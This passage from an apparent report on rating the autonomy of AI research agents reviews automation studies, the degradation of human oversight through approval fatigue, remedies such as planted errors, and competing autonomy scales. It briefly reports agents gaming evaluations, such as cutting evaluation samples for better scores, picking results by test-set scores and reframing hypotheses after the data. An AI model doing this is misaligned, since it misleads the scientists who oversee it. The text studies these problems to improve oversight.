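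After a failure, students took longer to recover, and then got through fewer boxes, if they had been using Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making. Both levels queued boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley thought that students were concentrating on future boxes and had lost track of the current ones. Batch Processing, which was among the best levels in normal operation, was therefore among the worst in a failure. A scientist who queues all 40 training runs at once could similarly be planning next week's mixtures and miss a bug that is spoiling today's scores.

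Students understood the situation better when the computer selected options or helped to select them, probably because they had more time to watch the screen. They improved only on questions about understanding, such as which boxes had priority. Their perception and anticipation did not differ significantly between levels of automation.

The experiment was small. Thirty students did four trials each, for a total of 120 trials and an average of 12 per level, only six of which included failures. In a related dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, another 30 people did the simulation while also watching a gauge. Control switched between person and computer on various schedules, and the level of automation affected performance and awareness more than the length of time spent under it.

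### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Results from so few participants per level need to be combined with others. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. It combined the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if the machine takes over more of a function, or if it takes over functions later in the sequence from acquiring information to implementing a decision.

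The studies measured such different things that the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores. For each study they calculated Kendall's tau, a number from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means no consistent relation.

| Outcome | Number of studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
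| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They found no middle level that avoided the trade-off, which is evidence against the popular advice to choose medium automation.

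The effect seemed strongest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting the decision. Among six studies that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is plausibly because people have to keep track of the situation when they choose the action themselves. People also tend to remember material better when they have produced it themselves.

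That figure deserves less confidence than it usually gets. The −0.90 comes from only two of the six studies, because the others did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the only statistically significant result in the table would have been the benefit for routine performance. Because tau uses rankings, it also cannot show whether people performed slightly worse after a breakdown or were helpless.

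Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of the 18, but it fits the pattern poorly. It showed almost no overall relation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure, and situation awareness rose with automation. Recovery suffered when people were removed from implementation, especially with a queue, rather than from selection. Both results still support keeping a person active at some stage after the analysis, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended for risky decisions.

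### Tests with professional operators

Most participants in these studies were students doing unfamiliar tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the expected change in workload nor worse handling of failures, and concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

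Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the support system itself disappears or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working, and one would expect a good support system to help with a broken valve.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked crews how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An experienced operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance in failures. The crews' own ratings did indicate more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation,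 but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

The objection about the valve is the most serious, and it matters for research agents too. When a training run crashes, agents that read the error message and suggest a fix will probably make the scientist's job easier. But if the agents misread the results, more automation may make the error harder to find. The nuclear experiment is informative about failures like the crash, but not about misread results.

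Wickens and colleagues accept, though, that the reply does not establish that the lumberjack model holds for professional work. They admit that few studies with real operators existed when they did their meta-analysis, and they call the question open. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning raise the broader objection that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data on simple tasks cannot reliably predict performance in a power plant. They write from long experience, and their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists a series of simulator studies that goes back to 1997.

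One possible remedy is to show operators what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components, but a third experiment did not reproduce the benefit with automation that took over whole procedures. An AI research agent is more like the second kind of automation, so a live display of its actions may not be enough to keep its supervisor well informed.

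A supervisor's awareness also depends on what he or she does with the time that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that awareness deteriorated, compared with manual driving, when drivers did other tasks. Drivers of highly automated cars are more likely to do other tasks because they can look away from the road. For less automated driving, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Endsley and Kaber's students had little to do but watch the boxes, whereas a scientist with an automated project usually has other work and may have automated the project to make time for it.

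### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying difficulty. The more a machine can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, which leaves them least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. The cases left to them are also likely to be hard, since the machine handles the easy ones. Designers also often install a machine because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly.

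*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this irony to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is often also its supervisor, so they try to finish a job while judging whether each step is safe. After enough requests for permission, the user stops paying close attention to them. This approval fatigue differs from the shortage of reviewing time described earlier, because it can develop even when there is plenty of time for each request.

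Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work. In the sycophancy project, however, a scoring program could pass all its tests and still count a polite refusal to change an answer as a change.

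New researchers who have always used agents may never develop the skills that experienced researchers risk losing, such as recognising how a training run fails. Even experts rely too much on AI just outside their specialities, for example when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies use human approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisors even less careful. This can happen whenever approval doesn't reflect careful checking, even if no developer intends it.

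Their paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing and colonoscopy, or from users' own accounts of losing concentration. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to assess, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well, perhaps with better tools.

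### Remedies for tired supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues group their proposed remedies under six headings.

| Group of remedies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's; the agent presents alternatives before a consequential step |
| Decision design | Agents ask only about decisions that need judgement; software checks the routine properties; supervisors review related actions together |
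| Behavioural monitoring | Managers look for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same; planted errors test whether supervisors are paying attention |
| Training and exercises | Supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI and practise telling fluent output from correct output |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work |
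| Role design | Supervisors have relevant expertise, do not benefit from approving, and get credit for careful review |

Sharkey complains that a person who sees only one proposal starts from the machine's conclusion. To avoid this, the scientist could look at the raw scores and write down which mixture to train before opening the agents' recommendation for the three-day run. This takes a few minutes, and a disagreement between the two choices would be a good reason to investigate.

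Reviewing actions in batches could reduce approval fatigue by replacing 20 small requests with one larger one. The review would have to come before any irreversible action, while the supervisor can still stop it. Each review would also take longer, and a supervisor who skims a large batch may miss more problems than a supervisor who reads short requests.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, can show how well the supervisor detects errors. Suppose the research group hides 20 known errors among several days of requests, and the scientist catches 12. The measured detection rate is 60%, but with only 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The group would need many more planted errors to notice a small decline. Planted errors must also resemble real ones. The group can easily plant a missing comparison run, but not a flaw in the sycophancy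 metric that nobody has thought of yet.

These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know that managers track how long they spend on reviews can leave a request open while doing something else. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, and a research group under pressure to publish may well remove such features as soon as it can.

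### From ten-minute trials to long projects

The older experiments differ from research in how people learn about a failure. In Endsley and Kaber's trials, the computer handed over control, so the student knew at once that something had changed. The meta-analysis likewise measured manual performance after a complete breakdown. A crashed training run is similarly obvious, because it stops and leaves an error message. But a flawed analysis produces a plausible number, so the scientist has to suspect a problem before taking over. The recovery experiments may therefore understate how hard it is to supervise a research agent.

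Research is easier in another respect. A pilot may have seconds to recover, whereas a scientist who finds a bug can spend days reading logs before repeating the run. Poor situation awareness does less damage if the records are complete and nothing irreversible has happened. A supervisor's slowness to take over is therefore a smaller problem in research than in aviation, and unnoticed errors are a larger one.

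Researchers could score the older tasks because they knew the right answer, such as whether a box had reached the centre. Many research decisions have no such answer when the scientist makes them, and some never get one. For example, competent people may continue to disagree about whether six failed runs belong in an analysis. The trial in which an agent covertly favoured one option is therefore evidence that the agent influenced people, but it does not measure the errors they missed. The design procedure has the same problem, because nobody can estimate an agent's reliability without some way of recognizing its mistakes.

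The findings on complacency probably carry over best to research, because complacency depends on how often the machine seems to be right, and an agent whose errors go unnoticed will seem right more often than it is. It is less certain where the boundary between analysis and decision lies, because so few studies tested what happens there after a breakdown. Still, the evidence somewhat supports having the scientist choose among several mixtures before an expensive run, as does Sharkey's objection to single proposals. A good choice depends on good information from the agents, so the scientist should also look at some of the raw results.

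Skill loss is the hardest effect to judge from these experiments, because ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to do a job. In research it could build up over months as the scientist trains fewer models by hand. Regular practice without AI would be a fairly easy precaution. Carrying out two of the 40 training runs personally, only 5% of the total, would give the scientist recent experience of what a healthy run and a broken one look like.

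## How do the scales fit hypothesis, design, execution, analysis and write-up?

The four-function model describes how an operator deals with one situation, such as two aircraft on a collision course. A research project takes weeks and has five stages. The quickest way to apply the model to research is to match its four functions directly to the five stages.

### The simple mapping

In the simple mapping, reading earlier work is acquiring information, analysing results is analysing information, choosing a hypothesis is selecting a decision, and running the experiment is implementing it. The sycophancy group could just give each of these a level, which would at least separate an agent that only summarises papers from one that also picks the hypothesis.

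But design and write-up have no counterpart in the four-function model, and its order doesn't match that of research. The model puts analysis before the decision and implementation last. In research, analysis follows execution and usually leads to another experiment. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeat an eight-step cycle for each experiment, from exploring and planning to recording the result and starting again. One of these agents documented more than 40 experiments on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Each experiment carried out one decision and informed later ones.

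The stages also contain decisions of their own, even execution, which the simple mapping treats as pure implementation. Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent run out of memory during execution, conclude that its method "doesn't scale", and nearly abandon it. The real cause was one large matrix that the program didn't need. Once the agent replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

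The analysis stage, too, includes both calculations and a verdict. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents on a social-science question. Some runs included an instruction to favour the defensible approach whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The instruction changed one agent's verdicts but not the regression estimates behind them. The other agent's verdicts barely changed. A scientist who checked only the first agent's regressions would have missed the instruction's effect.

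The hypothesis stage is the hardest to fit, because a hypothesis sets the goal for everything that follows and the older scales mostly took goals as given. An air traffic controller doesn't choose whether to keep aircraft apart, and the operator of MIT's undersea arm already knew that the nut had to come off the bolt. The 1978 wording of level 10, under which the computer decides whether to do the job at all, is a partial exception. Even the scale for X-ray and neutron facilities in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) has the machine forming hypotheses only at the top level.

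### The nested mapping

A better mapping applies all four functions to each of the five stages, giving a grid of 20 cells. Similar grids exist. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* combines five levels of automation with ten phases of data-science work, divided into 43 sub-tasks. Ding and colleagues plot the parts of a research project against levels of autonomy. Le Houx separates carrying out an experiment from interpreting its data, which is a coarser version of the four functions. The grid below combines these ideas, but it is not a published scale, and nobody has tested whether different raters would fill it in the same way.

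The ten Sheridan–Verplank levels fit decisions best, so each cell names one decision, such as which papers to read under "acquiring information", and gives its level. This allows one scale throughout but loses some detail, because a level 7 choice of papers could mean that the agents skipped ten papers or ten thousand.

The levels in the table are one possible arrangement for the sycophancy project, chosen as an illustration and not as a recommendation.

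| Research stage | Acquiring information | Analysing information | Selecting a decision | Implementing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Which earlier papers to read: **7** | Which causes of sycophancy the papers point to: **7** | Which change to the training data to test: **3** | When to enter the hypothesis in the project record: **5** |
| Design | Which test sets to consider: **6** | How many repeat runs it takes to detect an effect: **4** | Which metric, comparisons and division of the 40 runs to use: **5** | When to lock the plan and the scoring code: **5** |
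| Execution | Which logs to collect: **8** | Why a run stopped: **7** | Whether to restart, repair or abandon it: **7** | When to launch the next small run: **7** |
| Analysis | Which runs to include: **5** | How to estimate the effect: **7** | Whether the results support the hypothesis: **7** | When to pass the verdict on to the write-up: **7** |
| Write-up | Which results and references to collect: **7** | How strongly the evidence supports each claim: **4** | Which claims to make: **4** | When to post the paper: **1** |

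In nine of the 20 cells, the agents wait for the scientist to choose or approve something. They pick the test sets after a veto window and make the other ten decisions by themselves. They report nine of those ten afterwards, and the scientist can ask about the logs.

The rows show that a single stage can mix levels of automation. In the hypothesis stage, the agents read the literature and work out the likely causes by themselves. They then offer three possible changes to the training data, and the scientist picks one.

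A cell can also contain several decisions at different levels, such as launching a small run and launching the three-day final run. Other decisions are hard to place, such as leaving out six failed runs, which could count as acquiring information for the analysis or as selecting a decision within it. The choice of cell matters little as long as the group gives the decision a level.

### Two projects with the same average

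The group could shorten the description by using only the column for selecting a decision, which would give a profile of 3 for hypothesis, 5 for design, 7 for execution, 7 for analysis and 4 for write-up. Another group doing the same project might have a profile of 7, 7, 3, 5 and 4, in the same order.

| Research stage | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | **3**: the scientist picks one of three changes to the training data | **7**: the agents pick one and report it |
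| Design | **5**: the agents adopt a plan once the scientist approves it | **7**: the agents adopt a plan and report it |
| Execution | **7**: the agents deal with stopped runs and report what they did | **3**: the agents offer three ways to deal with a stopped run; the scientist picks one and carries it out |
| Analysis | **7**: the agents reach a verdict and report it | **5**: the agents record a verdict once the scientist approves it |
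| Write-up | **4**: the agents recommend a set of claims; the scientist decides | **4**: the agents recommend a set of claims; the scientist decides |

Both profiles contain the same five numbers in a different order, so they have the same average (26 ÷ 5 = 5.2), median, highest level and lowest level. Any summary that ignores which number belongs to which stage would be the same for both projects.

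The first scientist decides what the project is about and how to test it, but learns the conclusion only after the agents have reached it. The second can reject a doubtful conclusion but has no influence over the question or the metric. If the agents choose a metric that rewards a model for contradicting everyone, the first scientist can object before the first run, while the second may notice only after the group has spent its computing budget.

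The second scientist may also be busier. If 15 of the 40 runs stop early, the second makes 15 choices about restarting and repairing them, while the first makes none. Nobody on the second project has decided whether the question was worth asking, but a count of human decisions would make that project look more closely controlled.

Averaging would be a mistake even if the profiles contained different numbers. The levels are ordinal, so they have an order but no defined distances between them. An average treats the step from level 5 to 6, where the agents stop needing consent, as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which affects only reporting.

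Ranking projects by their average level is unreliable because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. A project at level 5 in every stage averages 5.0, and one with the profile 7, 7, 4, 4, 2 averages 4.8, so the first seems more automated. If someone who considers the loss of human consent at level 6 a big step renumbers levels 6 to 10 as 9 to 13, the levels stay in the same order, but the second profile becomes 10, 10, 4, 4, 2. Its average rises to 6.0 while the first project's stays at 5.0, which reverses the ranking.

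The ZGCM Team (2026) reports in *ZGCM-1* mean autonomy ratings for 11 kinds of task in building a language model, but warns that small differences between the means are not meaningful. The team also assigned each task its own level by consensus, and concluded that these separate levels describe autonomy better than a single level for the whole workflow.

Reporting the highest level avoids the arithmetic but is also a poor summary. In the 20-cell table, the highest level is 8, for the choice of which logs to collect. A group that lowered that decision to level 7 would reduce its headline rating without giving the scientist any more influence over the paper.

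Ding and colleagues classify each research system by the highest level it reaches, then count it at that level in every part of the research it automates. This is a reasonable way to organise a survey, and they describe the levels as coarse labels. But a system that feeds its results into its next experiment and also drafts papers counts as closed-loop in the map's row for writing, even if it drafts each paper once from a fixed template. Anyone who reads the map as rating each stage separately would overestimate how much freedom the systems have in writing.

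### How one decision limits the next

Readers can misinterpret even a full grid if they treat its cells as independent. The scientist's choice among three hypotheses is at level 3, but the agents have already chosen what to read and which causes to take seriously. Suppose ten changes to the training data are plausible and one is the best. If the agents' shortlist includes it 60% of the time, and the scientist recognises it in 90% of those cases, the project tests it 54% of the time. Even a scientist with perfect judgement could raise that only to 60%.

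AI research systems can shortlist datasets arbitrarily. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two systems 20 invented datasets and asked them to pick four for testing a method. Each dataset had a random name and was listed with an earlier method's best score, which was higher for easier datasets. The systems tended to pick datasets with high earlier scores, or the first few on the list. They didn't favour the datasets on which their own methods did well, so this was probably not an attempt to inflate results. Still, a scientist who approved the four datasets after seeing only their names would not know that the order of the list had influenced the choice.

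A design decision can also limit what a person can find in the analysis stage. If the agents write only test questions in which the user is wrong, the metric cannot detect a model that contradicts everyone. Even a scientist who did the whole analysis by hand, at level 1, would miss the problem, because the data include no user who is right.

The choice of which models to test similarly limits what analysis can show. One of Zimmer and colleagues' agents studied the order in which a compression method rounds a model's weights. On one small model, a better order reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 20%. On other models, the reduction ranged from 0.1% to 74%, which no analysis of the first model alone could have shown.

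Execution decisions that seem minor can do the same damage. Zimmer and colleagues report that an agent changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its scores and gave it an unfair advantage over competing methods. A group might reasonably let agents speed up a slow script at level 7, but changing the number of samples is a design decision, which requires approval in the 20-cell table.

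In closed-loop research, the analysis of one round determines the design of the next. Suppose the sycophancy agents divide the 40 runs into four rounds of ten, and the scientist approves the plan for the first round. The agents then pick the mixture that looks best and test variations of it in the next ten runs, and so on. If nobody approves the later rounds, the agents have designed 30 of the 40 runs, even though the table puts design at level 5. To keep design at that level, the scientist would have to approve each round, or approve in advance a rule for choosing the next mixtures.

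The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe automated research workflows in which people also identify relevant variables or interpret unexpected results. How much of this help is needed depends partly on what triggers each new step in the loop. Ding and colleagues classed nine systems as closed-loop. In seven, the trigger was an internal signal such as a benchmark score or an automated review. Only one, a materials-science platform that predates language-model agents, used physical measurements to choose its next experiment. If a loop depends on a flawed metric, each round moves the project further towards whatever the metric rewards.

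By the write-up stage, many of these choices are hard to see. Both systems in the study by Luo and colleagues chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which should have served only for the final check. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers identified methodological flaws with 51% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Its accuracy was 74% when it also had the logs and code. Control over the claims, at level 4, is therefore much less useful to a scientist who sees only the agents' draft.

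### A hypothesis that changes after the data arrive

The scales are hard to map onto these stages when agents revise their hypothesis partway through a project. Suppose a scientist picks the hypothesis that training on examples of polite disagreement makes a model less sycophantic. After 40 runs, this training seems to make no difference. But the agents notice that models trained on shorter answers were less sycophantic, and they draft a paper arguing that short answers are the remedy.

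On the simple mapping, all of this counts as analysis, which the group put at level 7, so the agents seem to have stayed within their permissions. On the nested mapping, they made decisions in several cells. Deciding that polite disagreement had failed was an analysis decision, made at level 7 as agreed. Adopting the idea about short answers was a hypothesis decision, which the agents also made at level 7, although the group had set it at level 3, with a shortlist for the scientist. Deciding what to claim is a write-up decision at level 4, so the scientist can still reject the draft, but may not realise that the hypothesis came after the data.

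Presenting such a hypothesis as the original plan is called HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists it among the ways researchers who experiment on AI agents can mislead readers, along with choosing which runs to exclude after seeing the results. HARKing is risky because some pattern will almost always turn up. If the sycophancy agents run independent checks on 20 irrelevant features of the training data, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 64%.

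Changing direction can also be good research, and an agent that has to stick to its first hypothesis can miss useful findings. Zimmer and colleagues had a new method for pruning language models (removing some of their weights) that gave inconsistent results. They asked an agent to find out why and to fix or replace the method. The agent found that the mathematics behind the method was wrong. While investigating, it noticed that pruning affected the rows of a weight matrix very unevenly, with some losing over half of their output and others less than a tenth. It then proposed an adjustment to the remaining weights that reduced perplexity by 18% to 50% on models of five sizes.

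The pruning project also shows a weakness of the nested mapping, because the level depends on how broadly the researchers worded the task. If their hypothesis was that a better choice of weights to remove would solve the problem, the agent replaced that hypothesis, but if the goal was only to beat the existing methods, it changed just the design. Two raters could therefore reasonably disagree about the level. A research group can reduce this ambiguity by writing down, before the first run, which changes would count as a new hypothesis.

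The agents must also record such a change when it happens. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system for this purpose and tested it on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. Each hypothesis gets an entry with the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and nobody can erase the earlier entries. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. A refined hypothesis gets a new entry linked to the old one.

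In one project, the agent's stated belief in a hypothesis about electronic structure started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. The agent entered a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and then looked elsewhere. A reader can follow these changes in the log. A comparable agent without the system spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating its stated beliefs, but it had no instructions to record beliefs, and the comparison used only three runs of each agent.

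The log shows when a hypothesis changes, but it doesn't give a person any say in the change. The agent sets the probabilities and interprets the evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi also found that every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended up as supported. Either the agent's confident guesses were good, or it didn't test them hard enough. For the sycophancy project to keep its hypothesis decisions at level 3, each new entry would have to trigger an approval gate, with alternatives for the scientist to choose from.

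The new hypothesis also needs new data. In the crystal study, the agent tested its final rules on compounds it had not examined when forming the rules. The sycophancy group could similarly hold back eight of the 40 runs and use them to train four models on short answers and four on long ones. If answer length made no difference, the chance that all four short-answer models would be less sycophantic than all four long-answer models is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. The scientist has to set these runs aside at the start, because agents free to use all 40 may have none left when the new hypothesis appears.

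## How have AI research agents been rated, and where do the stages sit now?

Most published ratings give a whole AI research agent one number on a scale of five or six levels, which is much coarser than a grid of 20 cells. The scales grade different things, such as how much the user takes part, whether results feed back into new experiments, or who checks the findings. The same agent can therefore be at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another, even if both raters apply their definitions correctly.

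### Five scales and their levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, covers agents of every kind. Ding and colleagues developed a scale for their survey of research systems, and another survey, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), has a stricter one. Ross King, who led the work on the robot scientist Adam, proposes six levels for automated science in general in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The last scale, from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, grades single tasks within AI research and development. Anthropic later used it to report on its own work.

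| Level | Feng, McDonald and Zhang | Ding and colleagues | *AutoResearch AI* | King | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not used) | System assists | People do everything | Ordinary computing tool | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | User is an operator | System searches and codes; a person drives | People lead, AI assists | One bounded task | AI helps marginally |
| 2 | User is a collaborator | System completes one part of the research alone | AI executes, people verify | Several linked tasks, with repeated human intervention | AI assists; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
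| 3 | User is a consultant | System links several parts, from idea to report | AI leads, people assist | Closed loop within a fixed question | AI does large chunks; a person makes the calls |
| 4 | User is an approver | System's results feed into its next step | Routine research needs no people | Research programme within a broad field | AI leads; a person supervises and approves outputs |
| 5 | User is an observer | Open-ended research | (not used) | System finds important problems itself | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement |

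Levels with the same number do not correspond. Closed-loop research, for example, is level 3 for King and L4 for Ding and colleagues.

The research scales appear to take their numbering from SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers, whose standard J3016 grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Some of the boundaries between levels are also similar. At SAE level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road constantly. At SAE level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when alerted. *AutoResearch AI* has nearly the same boundary between its L2, where people routinely verify the results, and its L3, where they mostly deal with exceptions.

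The comparison with cars has a weakness. A car can often detect that it has reached its limits, such as when heavy rain blocks its sensors, but a research agent may have no sign that it needs human help.

### What each scale counts

Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade the user's involvement. An operator makes the plans and asks the agent for help. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback on the agent's plans but may be unable to edit its work directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or reaches an action that needs consent. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. In the sycophancy project, a scientist who discusses the plan for the 40 runs and requests changes is a consultant, while one who can only accept or reject it is an approver.

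The "user" can be another AI agent, so a research project can have an approver but no person in the loop. For example, one agent may need a second agent's consent before each training run.

Ding and colleagues mainly grade how much of the research process a system connects. Besides initiative (who picks the next action) and judgement (who decides whether a finding is valid), they consider three things:

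- Execution is whether the system runs experiments without approval for each step.
- Iteration is whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results.
- Accountability is whether the developers disclose the logs, prompts and human interventions.

They then derive one level from all five, which hides a lot of variation between systems. LLM-AutoSciLab, one of their L4 systems, needs no human input after launch. CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020, is also at L4, although it allowed human input at each step and its developers released no code or logs. The two systems share a level because their results determine what they do next. A system can therefore be at L4 on this scale with a person in the loop.

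Ding and colleagues divide L4 in two by what the feedback achieves. In a mechanical loop, the system reruns or adjusts its work according to an internal score. In an externally validated loop, something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determines whether the hypothesis changes. CAMEO is the only externally validated case. MASTER, another materials science system, comes close, but it optimises a computed score and an expert reads the results only after the run. ChatBattery's final candidate was made in a laboratory, but Ding and colleagues put the system at L3 because that test came at the end and did not guide each round.

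The sycophancy project would have a mechanical loop if the agents picked each new data mixture by its benchmark score. It would have a validated loop only if the choice depended on something independent of the agents, such as people's ratings of the models' conversations.

*AutoResearch AI* grades systems by who leads the work and who has to verify it. A system that goes from an idea to a finished paper is still at L2 if people must assess whether the paper is valid. An L3 system would decide for itself which lines of work to continue or drop, and its results would be credible without routine human checks. The survey concludes that current systems are approaching L3 but have not fully reached it, and that L4 is an upper bound.

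This definition combines permission with quality. Suppose a group lets its agents post papers that nobody has read. The system would rank very high on a scale of permission, but it stays at L2 on the *AutoResearch AI* scale because its papers still need checking.

King's levels describe only how much people intervene. He wants evaluators to report capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk separately. From level 3 upwards, the levels differ in how much people fix in advance. At level 3, people set the question and the range of possible experiments, and at level 4 they set only a broad field, resources, ethical limits and review points. Chen and colleagues' experiment with teams of agents would be around level 3, because people had set its goal and limits.

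Epoch AI grades tasks instead of systems. Denain, Kwon and Ho listed more than 60 tasks in a frontier AI company's research, from monitoring training runs to deciding which experiment to do next, and rated how far current AI automates each one. They followed the approach of O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer researchers was too vague to use. They split a task when AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. The result is much closer to a profile than to a single level. The ratings are their own estimates, which they call "quite subjective".

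### One system at L2 and L4

The scales can differ widely in how they rate the same system, such as The AI Scientist, a program that Lu and colleagues presented in 2024. A person gives the program a topic and a template of working code. It then generates ideas, runs experiments, analyses the results and writes papers, which a language model reviews.

Ding and colleagues put The AI Scientist at L4, the highest level that any system in their survey reached, because its results influence its next step. They classify its loop as mechanical. *AutoResearch AI* lists the same program as an example of L2, because people still have to judge whether its papers are valid, new and reproducible. The two ratings are compatible, since a program can feed its own results back into its work and still need someone to check its output.

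King describes The AI Scientist as only partly able to revise its ideas and tightly bound to its starting code, which suggests level 2 or 3 on his scale. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, a user who starts the program and waits for the papers would be an observer, which is L5. Across the scales, the same program could be at level 2, 3, 4 or 5. A reader who applies the *AutoResearch AI* definition to "level 4" would think that AI already does routine science without people.

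These levels cannot be converted into one another, because each scale leaves out information needed to rate a system on another. An L4 rating in Ding and colleagues' survey, for example, does not indicate whether anyone checks the results. To rate a system on all five scales, an evaluator would have to know who sets the question, what the system does when nobody responds, what triggers its next experiment, and who decides whether a finding is sound. Describing these facts would be more useful than giving any of the levels.

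Raters can disagree even when they use the same scale. A second coder independently rated ten of the systems that Ding and colleagues rated, and gave only five the same autonomy level as the first coder. Two people choosing at random among the three levels in regular use, L2 to L4, would agree on about three of the ten. The coders agreed 60% of the time on how developers checked novelty and selected results, and 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released.

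The test covered only ten systems, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The first coder had read the full papers, while the second saw only the abstracts. Abstracts rarely include details such as how developers selected their results, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information rather than vague definitions. A fair test would give both coders the full papers, which Ding and colleagues leave for future work.

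### Which parts of research the systems automate

Ding and colleagues also divided a research project into ten parts and counted how many of their 24 working systems automate each one. The table shows which of the five stages each part belongs to.

| Part of the research | Stage | L2 systems | L3 systems | L4 systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Hypothesis | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Literature review | Hypothesis | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
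| Hypothesis generation | Hypothesis | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Experiment design | Design | 0 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Coding | Execution | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Running experiments | Execution | 1 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| Analysis | Analysis | 1 | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| Writing | Write-up | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Reviewing | (checks the other work) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Closed-loop iteration | (links the stages) | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

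Each system appears in every row whose work it does, so the columns add up to far more than 24. The L4 column includes one system, Claw AI Lab, whose developers claim a closed loop but have not released evidence of how it works.

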